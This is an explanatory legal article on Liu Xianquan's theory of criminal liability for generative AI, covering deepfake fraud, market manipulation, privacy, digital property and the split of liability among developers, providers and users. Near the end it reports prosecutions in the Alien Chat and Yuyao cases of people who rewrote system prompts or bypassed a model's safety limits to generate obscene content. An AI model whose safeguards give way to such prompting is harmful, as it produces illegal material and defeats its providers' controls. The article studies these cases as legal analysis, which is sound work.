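# Liu Xianquan on criminal liability for crimes involving ChatGPT and generative AI

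## Who is Liu Xianquan, and how did he classify AI before ChatGPT?

Liu Xianquan is a professor of criminal law at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. He writes about how artificial intelligence affects Chinese criminal law, and since 2023 he has focused much of that work on generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request. He bases his position on three stages of AI (ordinary, weak and strong), which he worked out several years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He places ChatGPT in the weak stage, where only people and organisations can be guilty of a crime. He thinks a strong AI, if one ever exists, could itself be guilty.

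Liu's main field is economic crime. In an afterword to Liu (2021), *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of artificial intelligence"), the Japanese criminal lawyer Takaaki Matsumiya calls Liu the leading researcher on economic criminal law in China and mentions his doctorate from Erasmus University in the Netherlands. Liu still publishes on the stock and futures markets. Liu (2026), in *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制*, proposes adding the abuse of "technological advantage" to the offence of market manipulation.

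Liu Xianquan came to AI through his work on property crime. By 2017 he was arguing, in an article on online property offences, that a cash machine is a robot and more than a machine. That same year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a hostile review of legal writing on AI, Liu Yanhong (2019) says that criminal-law work on the subject exploded from then on. Liu Xianquan's article on criminal responsibility, which sets out his classification of AI as it stood before ChatGPT, appeared in Chinese at the start of 2019. Sun Wen translated it into Japanese under Matsumiya's supervision.

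### The criminal law he starts from

Chinese courts can convict natural persons and organisations, which the criminal code calls "units". Lawyers use the term "subject of criminal responsibility" for anyone or anything that a court can convict and punish. The 1979 code left organisations out. Liu says this was partly because nobody can imprison or execute a company. Legislators later added them, allowing courts to fine the organisation and punish the people responsible within it. Wu (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, points out that legislators have made no such provision for AI.

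A human defendant must also have the capacity for recognition and control. Recognition means understanding the nature and consequences of one's actions, and control means being able to choose whether to act. A person who loses these abilities through severe mental illness is not criminally responsible for what they do in that state.

Criminal liability also depends on fault, which can be intent or negligence. A person acts with intent if they know an act will cause harm and want or accept that result. Negligence is carelessness, and Liu stresses that it is punishable only when a statute provides for it, the defendant breached a duty of care, and serious harm followed. If there is neither intent nor negligence, the harm is an accident and nobody is guilty.

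Finally, every offence protects some good, which Chinese lawyers, following German usage, call its legal interest. For theft it is property, and for market manipulation, Liu says, it is the order of the market. Some traders place large orders and cancel them at once to fake demand. Whether this is manipulation is disputed, but Liu counts it as such even where the trader has invented no facts, because it damages the way the market sets prices.

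### Yesterday, today and tomorrow

In his 2019 article, Liu describes ordinary robots as the "yesterday" of the technology, weak AI as its "today" and strong AI as its "tomorrow". He says that as machines gain the capacity for recognition and control, human consciousness and will play a smaller part in what the machines do. Because he considers free will the core of criminal responsibility, he concludes that responsibility must shift accordingly.

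Liu's first stage is the ordinary robot, which cannot learn. It performs a simple task that previously needed a person, and it acts only within its program. His examples are the cash machine and the programmed arm on a factory line. If someone commits a crime with such a device, only the user is liable. The maker is no more liable than the maker of a kitchen knife used in a stabbing. In 2019 Liu called these devices "ordinary robots" and reserved the term AI for the later stages. By 2025 he was calling the first stage "ordinary AI" but used the same examples.

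Weak AI adds deep learning, the training of layered networks on large amounts of data. Liu's examples from the time include shopping recommendations, the Go programs that beat the world's best players, self-driving cars and systems that hold conversations. These systems can outdo people at particular tasks, but Liu holds that they have no consciousness or will of their own, and that they can recognise or control things only within limits their designers and users have set. He calls them tools and places responsibility for the harm they cause on the developer and the user.

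If a developer and a user plan a crime together, the ordinary rules on joint crime apply. If they have no common plan, Liu divides responsibility as follows.

| Situation | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| The system is built only for crime, and the user knows it | Intentional crime | Intentional crime |
| The system is built only for crime, but the user believes it lawful | Intentional crime | Negligence if the user had a duty to foresee the harm; otherwise none |
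| The system is lawful and sound, and the user misuses it | None | Intent or negligence, depending on the user's state of mind |
| Careless design leaves a flaw, and the user knowingly exploits it | Negligence | Intentional crime |
| Careless design leaves a flaw, and the user is careless too | Negligence | Negligence |
| The harm comes from the limits of the technology or a cause nobody could foresee | None | None |

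He adds that both parties should bear heavier responsibility than people who commit crimes with ordinary robots, because the developer's programming has put more of the "human" element into the machine.

Liu's argument about driverless cars depends heavily on legislation. Traffic offences apply to people engaged in transport, and a driverless car has only passengers. Liu excuses passengers who do not interfere with the car, because they have contributed nothing to a crash, and blames whoever designed the program. But negligence requires a duty of care, so he supposes that a statute requires designers to make their cars obey the traffic rules. He says that China had only trial rules for road testing at the time. The designer's liability was therefore a proposal for future law, although he writes that there seems to be no doubt about it.

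A strong AI could decide and act on its own consciousness and will, beyond the range of its programming. Liu would hold such a machine criminally responsible, alone for crimes it committed by itself and jointly with any developer or user who took part. He argues that it could recognize its conduct through its electronic eyes and ears and the moral and legal rules in its program, and control that conduct through its processing speed and its power to choose whether to act. He also argues that a strong AI would be more like a human being than a company is, and companies can already be convicted of crimes.

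He answers the objection that no existing punishment fits a machine by arguing that legislators should first decide what is a crime and then devise penalties, as they did for organisations. For an AI without a body, he suggests that a court could order the deletion of data, changes to the program that limit its ability to learn, or deletion of the program itself, which he compares to the death penalty. Robots with bodies could be confined and re-educated, or destroyed.

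Liu defends legislating for strong AI, which does not exist, as a precaution. If lawyers prepare for it and it never comes, they have worried needlessly, but if it comes and they have not prepared, it may be too late to control. This assumes that preparing does almost no harm, which is in tension with his warning in the same article that legislation preoccupied with risk can hold back innovation. His view of how likely strong AI is rests largely on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and he discounts the reassurances of Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, as those of a businessman. Neither point is evidence about whether a learning system can acquire a will. Liu has nonetheless grown more confident since, and in August 2026 he described the present as a transition from weak to strong AI.

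### What the three labels measure

Liu puts the "human" share of an ordinary robot at 10 to 30 per cent, that of weak AI at perhaps 50 to 70 per cent, and that of strong AI at above 90 per cent or even above 100. He offers no way to measure these shares. To support the figure for weak AI, he cites a 2017 contest in which a medical imaging system identified rectal cancer on scans slightly more accurately than hospital doctors, and far faster. That result shows skill at one task but cannot establish a ratio of human to machine, so the percentages are best read as figurative.

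Liu distinguishes weak AI from ordinary robots by a technical test, whether the system can learn, but he distinguishes strong AI from weak AI by what is in effect a legal test. The abstract of his 2024 article *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* explains "independent consciousness and will" as the capacity for recognition and control, which Chinese law already requires of a human defendant. Calling a system "strong" therefore implies that it meets the main condition for criminal responsibility. The claim that a strong AI could be guilty follows almost from the definition, and the hard question is how anyone could tell that a particular system is strong.

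English-speaking readers may understand Liu's labels in a different sense. The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 as a name for a thesis he was attacking, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Liu credits Searle with the term but presents him as a believer in the thesis. In Searle's usage, running the right program is enough for a mind, while Liu's strong AI shows its will by going beyond its program.

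The English translations of Liu's terms can also cause confusion. In the English abstract of Liu (2025), *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护*, an article on privacy, weak AI appears as "artificial narrow intelligence" and strong AI as "artificial general intelligence". Those English terms usually describe how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, but Liu's distinction is about will. He would therefore classify a system that could do every kind of office work as weak AI if it acted only on instruction and within its programming.

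### The cash machine

Liu's favourite example is the cash machine, which belongs to the first stage and which he was still using in August 2026. In *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响*, Liu (2026) says that the cash machine created no new kind of property or owner, so the legal interest behind property offences stayed the same. But it did create new ways of committing these offences, which raised the question of how to classify them, such as whether someone who finds a bank card and uses it to withdraw money from a machine commits credit card fraud or theft.

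Liu thinks the criminal code is right to classify using another person's card at a cash machine as credit card fraud. The difficulty is that fraud, in its basic form, requires deceiving someone, who hands over property because of the mistake, and a machine does not seem to be someone who can be deceived. Liu answers that the Chinese word for robot, *jiqiren*, literally means "machine person". The cash machine checks the customer's identity by password, fingerprint or face, which a bank clerk used to do. Because that task needed a human brain, he argues, the machine has a human element and is more than an ordinary tool, though it is not a person, since it does not read newspapers or fall in love. An offender can deceive the clerk, so an offender can also deceive the machine that does the clerk's checking.

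Liu treats malfunctioning machines differently. In 2006 a man named Xu Ting, with about 170 yuan in his account, withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty ATM. Liu observes that the card, the customer and the password were all genuine, so Xu had deceived nothing. Liu compares a broken machine to a person who has lost the capacity for recognition and control through mental illness, and considers taking money from either to be theft. Fu (2008), in *Analysis on the legal nature of malicious withdrawal from a defected ATM*, also classed such withdrawals as theft, specifically from a financial institution, and noted that the minimum sentence for an extremely large amount was life imprisonment.

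Exploiting the same device can be fraud or theft, depending on whether the offender takes advantage of its checking function or a mechanical fault. The category determines the offence, but the person using the device is guilty in both cases.

Liu anticipates the complaint that this is wordplay, but there is a more substantial argument for the rival view that using a found card at a cash machine is theft. That view fits with treating the cash machine as a plain machine, a position Liu attributes to the criminal law scholar Zhang Mingkai. On this view, a machine has no mind and so cannot be mistaken, which means the offender has simply taken the money. Liu's own account of how the machine works lends this some support. He says a lawful withdrawal needs a valid card, the right password and an authorised holder, but the machine checks only the card and the password. When a finder who knows the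 password uses the card, both checks give the correct result. It is hard to identify a mistake by the machine, since it never formed a belief about the holder. Liu replies that the program embodies its programmers' will, and that a clerk shown the same card and password would also have paid out. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether fraud requires an actual mistaken belief or only a check that has failed in its purpose.

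Judges have not always classified such cases as Liu's rule would suggest. In SHINE's *Price to pay for stealing from ATMs, says judge*, a Shanghai judge warns that taking money with a card someone has left in a machine is credit card fraud, which matches Liu's result. Chen (2026), in *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生 专家建议构建“行政前置刑法兜底”分层治理模式*, reports a Changsha case in which a university student used AI to animate still photographs, passed a payment app's face check with the video, and took more than 50,000 yuan from three people's accounts. Liu lists face recognition among the clerk's tasks that machines have taken over, so his reasoning suggests this was fraud, but the court convicted the student of theft and sentenced the student to one year and ten months in prison.

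## Which crimes does he say generative AI enables or changes?

Liu thinks generative AI mostly gives people new ways to commit existing crimes. In his 2024 article on generative AI and criminal capacity, he claims that ChatGPT and similar systems may change the kinds of conduct that make up traditional offences. In later articles, he relies mainly on offences already in the criminal code when a person uses the technology to defraud, defame or manipulate a market. He more often asks for new law when the target is personal information, privacy or digital property.

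### Fraud by imitation

In late April 2025, a man named Wu visited elderly people living alone in Huangshi, Hubei province. From their homes he called an accomplice, who used AI to imitate a grandson's voice. Three people handed over 60,000 yuan in cash, of which Wu received 1,700. Chen reports that the court convicted Wu of fraud, fined him and sentenced him to two years and one month in prison. The Supreme People's Court published the case in February 2026 as one of five typical cases.

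The ordinary offence of fraud covered the case. Wu and his accomplice used AI only to make their lie more convincing. They deceived human beings, so the dispute about cash machines never arose.

In *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制*, Liu (2026) attributes the danger of deepfakes to their realism and ease of use. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that someone has altered or made with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something. Liu describes three techniques: putting one person's face on another's body, matching lip movements to new speech, and projecting an operator's expressions onto the target's face in real time. He says these techniques use generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, a second classifies material as real or fake, and each improves by competing with the other.

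Liu bases his argument about realism on psychology experiments in which people who saw and heard signals at the same moment mostly responded to what they saw. He argues that false video therefore misleads people far more than false text. This cannot explain the Huangshi case, where the victims heard a voice but saw no picture. He also cites figures from DeepMedia, a company that sells detection tools and so has an interest in alarming numbers. By its count, voice deepfakes rose eightfold between 2022 and 2023, and video deepfakes rose threefold.

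The claim about ease of use has better support. CCTV.com's *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026) describes staff at a Beijing AI company uploading one portrait, one product photograph and a line of text, and getting a finished advertisement with speech and music about five minutes later. The report concerns an online account that had used the actor Wu Yue's cloned face and voice to sell a skincare product. The product had sold 16,492 units, worth an estimated 1.3 million yuan or more. Judges at Beijing's Haidian court reviewed published cases from January 2024 to June 2026 and see this kind of misuse moving from civil wrong towards crime.

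The five-minute advertisement also complicates Liu's distinction between deepfakes, which he says modify reality, and text-to-video systems such as OpenAI's Sora, which he says create it. A system that starts from a real portrait and invents everything around it does both, so a statute based on his technical distinction would miss many fakes. The Supreme People's Court avoided this problem in its September 2026 opinions on AI disputes. According to CCTV News's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), the court asks whether people can recognise the real person in the digital figure or voice, whatever software made it. Most of those opinions concern civil claims, with only a general provision on crime.

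### Sexual deepfakes and the people who share them

Liu argues that making and spreading a sexual deepfake can be defamation, but not forcible indecency and insult. That offence, under Article 237 of the criminal code, involves using violence, threats or other means to molest someone or insult a woman by force. Ordinary public insult is a separate offence, covered with defamation in Article 246, and his argument does not rule it out.

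His classification fits his view that a deepfake is wrong because it is "substantive forgery", a serious distortion of the truth that damages or endangers something the criminal law protects. Defamation is also about falsehood, since the offender invents facts that harm a person's reputation. Forcible indecency is about compulsion, and someone who pastes a stranger's face into a pornographic film has not forced that person to do or undergo anything. A court could stretch "other means" to cover it, but the word "forcible" would then have little meaning.

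Charging defamation rather than forcible indecency disadvantages victims. Defamation carries at most three years in prison, against five for the basic form of forcible indecency. Victims also normally have to bring the case themselves, which is hard when the culprit is anonymous, unless the act seriously harms public order or the national interest. Defamation is also poorly suited to fakes that are labelled as such. CCTV.com reports that several recent videos using people's likenesses without permission carried a notice that they contained AI-generated content, and that the people behind them were using the notice as a shield. If viewers know that a sexual video is artificial, it is hard to say that anyone has asserted a false fact, although the victim is still humiliated. Public insult looks like the better charge in such cases.

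In *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏* (2024), Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi complain that lawyers dealing with face-swapping prefer offences that protect society at large, even when this requires reasoning by analogy, and so neglect the harm to individuals. They propose that if one act damages different kinds of legal interest, the court should recognise each offence it fulfils. If there were several acts, the court should punish them cumulatively instead of choosing the gravest. A person who sold pornographic face-swaps and separately used them to smear the woman depicted might then be punished for both obscenity and defamation.

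Liu's conclusions on deepfakes do not mention obscenity, which matters more in practice than this omission suggests. Chen Wei, a law professor whom Chen quotes, finds that AI crime in China's courts is concentrated in property offences and obscene material.

Liu also would not criminalize spreading deepfakes with only indirect intent, meaning that the person accepts the harm without wanting it. Someone who suspects that a clip is fake and forwards it anyway could not be guilty, though someone who posts a fake to ruin a colleague could be. Liu calls his general attitude "technological tolerance" and warns against intruding too far on lawful expression.

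His account of public trust gives another reason for this exemption. He imagines that a video of an official taking a bribe had a 90 per cent chance of being genuine before deepfakes became common and has a 50 per cent chance afterwards. The figures are invented, but if the real odds were similar, people who shared authentic news footage would constantly be accepting a risk that it was false, and punishing indirect intent could threaten them all. However, the exemption also protects the operator of a profitable channel who deliberately avoids checking whether videos are genuine. A narrower version might protect ordinary sharers but not anyone who keeps a video online after the victim has shown it to be fake.

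### Market manipulation

Liu's proposal to add "technological advantage" to the offence of market manipulation would be a fairly small change. Article 182 of the code already covers traders who abuse their advantage in funds, holdings or information, and it ends with a catch-all for other methods. In China's first criminal case on high-frequency trading, which Liu discusses at length, a Shanghai court used the catch-all to convict the company Yishidun. It had traded futures through its own untested software, concealed its accounts from regulators and beaten compliant traders to the best prices. Legislators have since amended the article to explicitly cover faking demand with cancelled orders.

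For tactics that the article does not list, Liu requires that the trader both seriously violate the principles of openness, fairness and impartiality and abuse a dominant position to control the market.

| Conduct | Liu's view |
|---|---|
| Flooding the exchange with orders to clog its systems and mislead others | Criminal if serious |
| Sending small orders to test how the market reacts | Not manipulation |
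| Several firms with similar algorithms selling at once, each deciding independently | Not manipulation, since nobody abuses a dominant position |
| A large fund buying or selling in stages and moving the price | Not manipulation, since there is no serious breach of the three principles |

Both conditions would still apply after his amendment. He proposes it so that judges need not rely on a vague clause, which they may interpret differently from place to place, and so that the code is consistent with the Securities Law, which already forbids automated trading that disrupts an exchange.

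AI makes intent harder to prove because a program may choose the individual trades. Liu proposes that investigators first look for trading that departs sharply from normal patterns. They would then check whether the software has a function designed to disturb the market, settings that go beyond any reasonable need to hedge risk, and a means for people to intervene. If the unusual trades match the software's design, he would infer that the trader intended the result, even if the software made some decisions itself.

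This is the most developed of his proposals, but little of it depends on generative AI. The only prosecution he analyses has a case number from 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. He opens with the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose founder also controls a large quantitative fund. That connection is evidence that the AI and quantitative trading industries are close, but not that a generative model has manipulated a market.

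### Rumours and help with crime

Liu says less about harmful content that targets nobody in particular. He warns that false news can spread too fast for regulators, unsettle financial markets and inflame political or religious conflict. He cites the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president seemed to order his soldiers to surrender. In his conclusions, he does not say which offence such material would fall under.

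Zhang (2026), in *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？*, cites a public security official who reported more than 170 cases of AI-generated online rumours in the first half of 2026 and action against more than 190 people. The official did not say how many of them faced criminal charges, so some may have received only administrative penalties.

A chatbot might also draft a scam script or malicious code on request. Liu's conclusions on deepfakes, markets, privacy and property do not cover this. His closest warnings are that deepfake tools lower the skill a criminal needs and that self-improving trading systems may keep finding new ways to escape detection. Under his 2019 scheme, only the user would be liable if the chatbot was lawful and sound.

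### Faces as personal information

The code punishes people who unlawfully sell, provide or obtain personal information, but it does not punish misuse on its own. Liu would add "illegal use" to the offence. Someone who animates a photograph from a public profile may have obtained the picture innocently and given it to nobody, so the harm comes entirely from how they use it.

China National Radio's *能点头会眨眼却不是真人，谁在帮AI深度伪造“假人脸”通过验证？* (2026) describes a Hangzhou case that partly tests the proposal. Two people, Zhang and Wang, collected phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details through a foreign messaging service. They turned the photographs into videos of nodding, blinking faces and used a virtual camera installed on a phone to feed the videos to a shopping platform's face check. Once inside the accounts, they sold the owners' delivery addresses and shopping-basket contents. They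 also charged fees for passing real-name checks on other people's behalf.

The court found that they had infringed the public's rights in personal information, which is a civil wrong. They could still be prosecuted, and much of the scheme already looks criminal, because the two sold information and may well have obtained it unlawfully. Liu's addition would matter most for the fake identity checks, in which they used a face without necessarily selling data or taking money. In the Changsha payment case, the student took money, so the court could convict for theft.

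Liu Yanhong and Jiang think new legislation on face-swapping is unnecessary if courts give full weight to every interest and act involved. Their approach would meet much of the demand for heavier sentences. But courts can only punish acts that are already crimes, and there may be none if the offender's only wrong is using a lawfully obtained face. Liu Xianquan's argument is therefore stronger on this point, although the gap he has found in the law is narrow. An offence of illegal use would also need a high threshold, or it could cover parody and family jokes.

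Liu separately proposes amending a 2017 judicial interpretation by China's highest court and procuratorate so that the offence clearly covers biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints. The interpretation sets the number of records that makes a case serious enough to prosecute, such as 50 for location or financial data and 5,000 for data in no special category, but it does not list biometric data. The amendment would be consistent with the special protection that biometric information has elsewhere in Chinese law.

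### Privacy and what a model can infer

In his 2025 article on privacy, Liu argues that a large model can produce private information that nobody stole or leaked, by processing "low-sensitivity" details until they identify an individual. He calls the result derivative private data. For example, a woman might mention a delayed train in one post, show the view from her window in another and complain about a clinic's opening hours in a third. Each post reveals little, but a system that combines them may infer where she lives and that she is ill.

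This kind of inference is hard to reconcile with consent. Under the older arrangement, which Liu calls "know and decide", people learn what a company wants to collect and choose whether to allow it. He thinks generative AI may replace this with "default and accept", because the ways it collects, processes and reuses information leave people with less and less control. The woman in the example could have agreed to make each post public, but nobody could have asked her to approve the model's conclusion before the model produced it.

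Chinese criminal law has no separate offence of invading privacy. It protects privacy indirectly, through offences against other personal rights or against public order. Liu says that scholars and courts often confuse privacy with personal information and personal data. He proposes a new crime of infringing citizens' privacy, which would operate alongside the indirect protection.

Civil law already partly addresses his concern. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions, as reported by CCTV News, a person invades privacy by using AI to trace and analyse someone's public phone number, accounts and social media posts to pry out private information. The court thus accepts that pieces of public information can together reveal something private. But the rule depends on the person's purpose being to pry, so it fits a stalker better than a company whose model draws such conclusions in ordinary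 business.

Liu's proposed crime would also be hard to apply to that company. If users have accepted its terms by default, it can use the shift he fears as a defence and argue that they consented. Legislators would first have to decide when default acceptance counts as consent, which is a question for data protection law. They would also have to decide how the new crime relates to "illegal use", since a man who used AI to find a former partner's address could commit both.

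### Digital property

Liu thinks that later AI, unlike the cash machine, has helped create new kinds of property. He lists data, the output of generative AI, virtual property on online platforms, virtual currency and NFTs (blockchain tokens that usually record a claim to a digital item). He expects these assets to become new targets of crime and says that violating rights in them may be copyright infringement or a property offence.

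The elements of the offences suggest how to distinguish theft from copyright infringement. A thief deprives the holder of something, while a copyright infringer copies or distributes a protected work for profit and leaves the owner with the original. Emptying someone's virtual-currency wallet therefore resembles theft. Selling unauthorised copies of an AI-generated picture resembles copyright infringement if the picture qualifies as a protected work. With an NFT, the answer depends on whether the offender transfers the token out of its owner's control or only copies the image attached to it.

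Neither theft nor copyright infringement covers data well. A person who copies a company's customer records leaves the originals in place, and copyright may not protect a plain list of facts. AI output raises a question of ownership, because a property crime needs a victim with a right to the thing taken. Liu holds that generative AI can perform the labour that creates property but cannot yet own the result, so a court would first have to identify the person or organisation that does.

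## Who is liable when generative AI is involved in a crime: developer, provider or user?

Liu treats today's generative AI as a tool, so he holds the people and organisations behind it responsible for its part in a crime. His 2019 scheme divides that responsibility between developer and user according to what each knew, intended or should have foreseen.

Often, one company trains a generative AI model, a second rents access to it and offers a chatbot under its own name, and members of the public use the chatbot. The second company may have had no part in training the model, but it writes the model's standing instructions and can close a customer's account. In his article on deepfakes, Liu proposes a tiered system of responsibility for network service providers in the age of AI, with stronger duties to control the technology.

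Tiered liability makes sense because companies differ in what they can control. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block a type of request once it learns of the danger, but a developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot do this for the copies other people run. In its September 2026 opinions on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open-source models from closed ones, when dividing liability among developers, providers and users.

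### How responsibility moves as systems improve

Liu writes in the abstract of his 2024 article that ChatGPT and similar systems may affect the "distribution and transfer" of criminal responsibility. His three stages suggest he means that responsibility spreads from the user to the developer as programming has more influence on the outcome, and that some of it would pass to the machine if strong AI arrived.

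Shifting liability towards the developer is easier to justify for a self-driving car than for a chatbot. A car's designers can decide that it must stop at red lights, but a language model's developers cannot list every answer it will give. As a model improves, it may need less direction from the user and become harder for the developer to predict. Since Liu holds no one liable for harm that nobody could foresee, greater capability could reduce the liability of both user and developer, while the system remains too weak, in his terms, to be responsible itself.

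Jiang Tao and Guo Xinyi (2025), in *生成式人工智能涉虚假信息犯罪的刑法归责*, describe the difficulty of assigning criminal liability for false information. Errors can come from a model's training data, its data labellers' biases, the model's own optimisation or users' feedback. Some of the people involved have little control over the result, and a user's reasonable trust in an answer may break the chain of causation.

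Chen Wei, the law professor who studied AI crime in China's courts, would divide responsibility by how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm. He told the reporter Chen that developers generally contribute most, because they control the algorithms and training data, and that platforms that neglect supervision deserve lighter sentences. But he holds the user fully responsible when a system only carries out a fixed instruction. If the system goes beyond the instruction, he would hold the user responsible for the harm they could foresee and be lenient about the rest. His ranking of developers as the largest contributors therefore helps only when the developer has done something wrong.

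### The two offences that matter most to providers

Two offences added to the criminal code in 2015 can apply to companies that provide online services. Each carries up to three years in prison.

The first offence, in Article 286-1, is refusing to perform information network security management duties. A network service provider commits it if it fails to perform a duty imposed by law or administrative regulation and then refuses to comply with a regulator's order to correct the failure. The offence also requires a serious result, such as the large-scale spread of illegal information, a damaging leak of users' data or the loss of evidence in a criminal case. A victim's complaint does not count as an official order.

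The second, in Article 287-2, is aiding information network crime. It applies to anyone who knows that another person is using an information network to commit a crime and provides technical support, advertising or payment services, if the circumstances are serious. It does not require an official order. The main difficulty is the knowledge requirement, because a company with millions of customers can be sure that some are fraudsters without knowing about any particular fraud. Courts may infer knowledge from facts such as abnormal prices or the supply of tools made specially for crime.

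Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, improve the model to prevent a recurrence and report the matter. It must also act against customers who use the service for illegal purposes. However, the Measures are not administrative regulations, because seven government departments issued them rather than the State Council. A prosecutor relying on Article 286-1 would therefore need to find the same duty in a higher-ranking source, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

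*生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究*, an article on regulating generative AI through criminal law, concludes that neither offence can apply to its providers. It proposes holding them liable for negligence instead, with new legislation as a clear basis. Ruling out both offences seems to go too far when a provider knows that a particular customer is running a fraud and keeps supplying the service, since that is technical support for a known crime. It is more convincing when the provider has only a general suspicion and has received no official order.

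### An invented example: scripts for a scam

Suppose a man called Gao uses a chatbot to write telephone scripts in which the caller pretends to be from a bank's security department. A gang uses the scripts to cheat pensioners out of 80,000 yuan. One company trained the model and another provides the chatbot. The table applies Liu's rules and the two network offences to different versions of this case.

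| What each party knew and did | User (Gao) | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao is in the gang but tells the chatbot he trains bank staff; the system is sound and neither company suspects him | Fraud | None | None |
| Gao is an office worker who reasonably believes the scripts are for a real bank | None; the gang commits fraud | None | None |
| Gao is in the gang, and the developer carelessly released a model that readily writes scam scripts | Fraud | None | Negligence under Liu's scheme, but no matching offence |
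| A regulator orders the provider to fix its failure to block illegal content, and it refuses | Fraud, if Gao knows of the scam | Refusal offence, if the other requirements are met | None |
| The provider learns what Gao is doing and keeps selling him access | Fraud | Aiding offence, if serious; fraud if it joined the plan | None |
| The developer builds the model for scams and knowingly supplies it to the gang | Fraud, if Gao knows of the scam | None, if it knows nothing | Fraud if it joined the plan; otherwise the aiding offence, if serious |

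A developer who carelessly helps a scammer is not criminally liable unless legislators create a new offence, because fraud requires intent and negligence is a crime only where a statute says so. Liu's category of negligent developers therefore matters mainly for harms that already have a negligent offence, such as death or serious injury. It might cover the developer of a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine, if the developer breached a duty to prevent this.

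The refusal offence also fits this example imperfectly. It partly targets illegal information that spreads widely, as on a social network, but a chatbot may give its script to one customer in private. The prosecutor would have to show that the scripts then spread widely, or rely on the article's catch-all for other serious circumstances.

### How much providers should have to do

In *ChatGPT类生成式人工智能产品提供者之刑事责任*, Liu Jie (2024) argues that a provider should generally not be criminally liable if its product meets national and industry standards at release and has no defect that current science could detect. After release, in his view, the provider has a moderate duty to manage safety and may be liable for breaching it.

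Liu Jie also wants to limit the aiding offence. He proposes a "comprehensive examination" and an "over half" rule for deciding whether a provider knew about the crime. This could protect a general-purpose service that a few criminals misuse. But the result would depend on what the court counts, since a small group of customers could produce most of a service's illegal output. A provider that knew all about one serious fraud could also escape liability because most of its other customers were honest. The rule would work better as a way to infer knowledge when there is no direct evidence.

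Jiang and Guo put users at the centre and give them the higher duty of care. Users who manipulate a system illegally, fail to review its output as required or fail to label it may be criminally liable. Developers' main duties are to clean their data and improve their models, and they may be liable if they deliberately contaminate the training data. Providers must warn of risks and intervene at graded levels. If they neglect these duties and refuse to correct the failure, they may commit the refusal offence.

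Graded intervention gives a provider a clearer standard than Liu Jie's moderate duty. In the scam example, the provider might first warn Gao, then block his requests and finally close his account. Graded intervention could also make Liu Xianquan's tiers more specific, although his proposal concerns providers' responsibilities and graded intervention concerns the steps they take. The need for an official order would remain, so a provider could still do nothing until a regulator noticed.

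Fang Huiying (2024), in *类ChatGPT系统的刑事风险与治理路径*, is stricter with developers. She calls them guarantors, a criminal law term for people who have a duty to prevent harm and may be liable if they fail. She thinks developers must do everything possible to foresee and stop criminal output. Taken literally, this duty is extremely demanding, because a determined user may always find another way around a safeguard. She softens it by arguing that criminal law should be used sparingly where civil or administrative rules work.

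Zhang Yipei (2024), in *基于ChatGPT的弱人工智能体犯罪刑法规制原则的确立与适用*, gives courts clearer criteria for judging negligence. Zhang would base a developer's duties on industry norms and the developer's own promises about the product, and would judge foreseeability by the technology of the time. Corporate compliance and the idea that society permits some risks would limit liability. These criteria fit Liu Xianquan's exemption for unforeseeable harm and make it easier to apply. But a developer might avoid duties by promising little.

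Liu Jie, Jiang, Fang and Zhang all work at Liu Xianquan's university, so the shared focus on human fault in their four articles is weaker evidence of a national consensus than it would be if they worked at different universities. Their disagreements about providers are still useful.

### The Alien Chat case

Shanghai's courts have heard a case involving a provider that deliberately removed a model's safeguards. In *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, Xu Shaoda (2026) describes the prosecution of two people behind the companion app Alien Chat. From May 2023, they and others developed the app, connected it to an overseas language model, and wrote and revised system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to overcome its moral limits. They launched the app that June and promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the characters' creators.

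The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. It collected more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one such chat.

In September 2025 the trial court convicted both defendants of making obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. On appeal, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence on 3 December 2026 to making and distributing obscene material for profit, but kept the sentences. Beijing News (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reports the same outcome, citing a defendant's family, and says the judgment is final. This is still a single crime, because the criminal code treats making and distributing as alternative forms of one offence.

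The case supports Liu's view that the people who control a tool should answer for its criminal use, but it does not fit neatly into his scheme. The defendants were users of the foreign model and developers of the app. About 29 per cent of the sampled chats were obscene, so it is hard to say they had built the system only for crime. The case also did not involve a lawful system misused by users alone, or a careless design. Liu's scheme needs another category for people who deliberately make a mixed-use system produce illegal material.

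The sample also shows the problem with an "over half" rule. Obscene chats were well under half of the total, but 94 per cent of the sampled users had taken part in one. The Alien Chat court did not need such a rule, because it convicted the defendants of their own crime rather than of aiding someone else's.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained why developers can count as makers of material that users request. Wang Chun and colleagues (2026), in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑*, report that a former game-company programmer named Zheng and five others bypassed a model's safety limits and sold a service that generated sexual chats and images. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and took in about 170,000 yuan. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and entered the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants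 had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It sentenced all six to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of them appealed.

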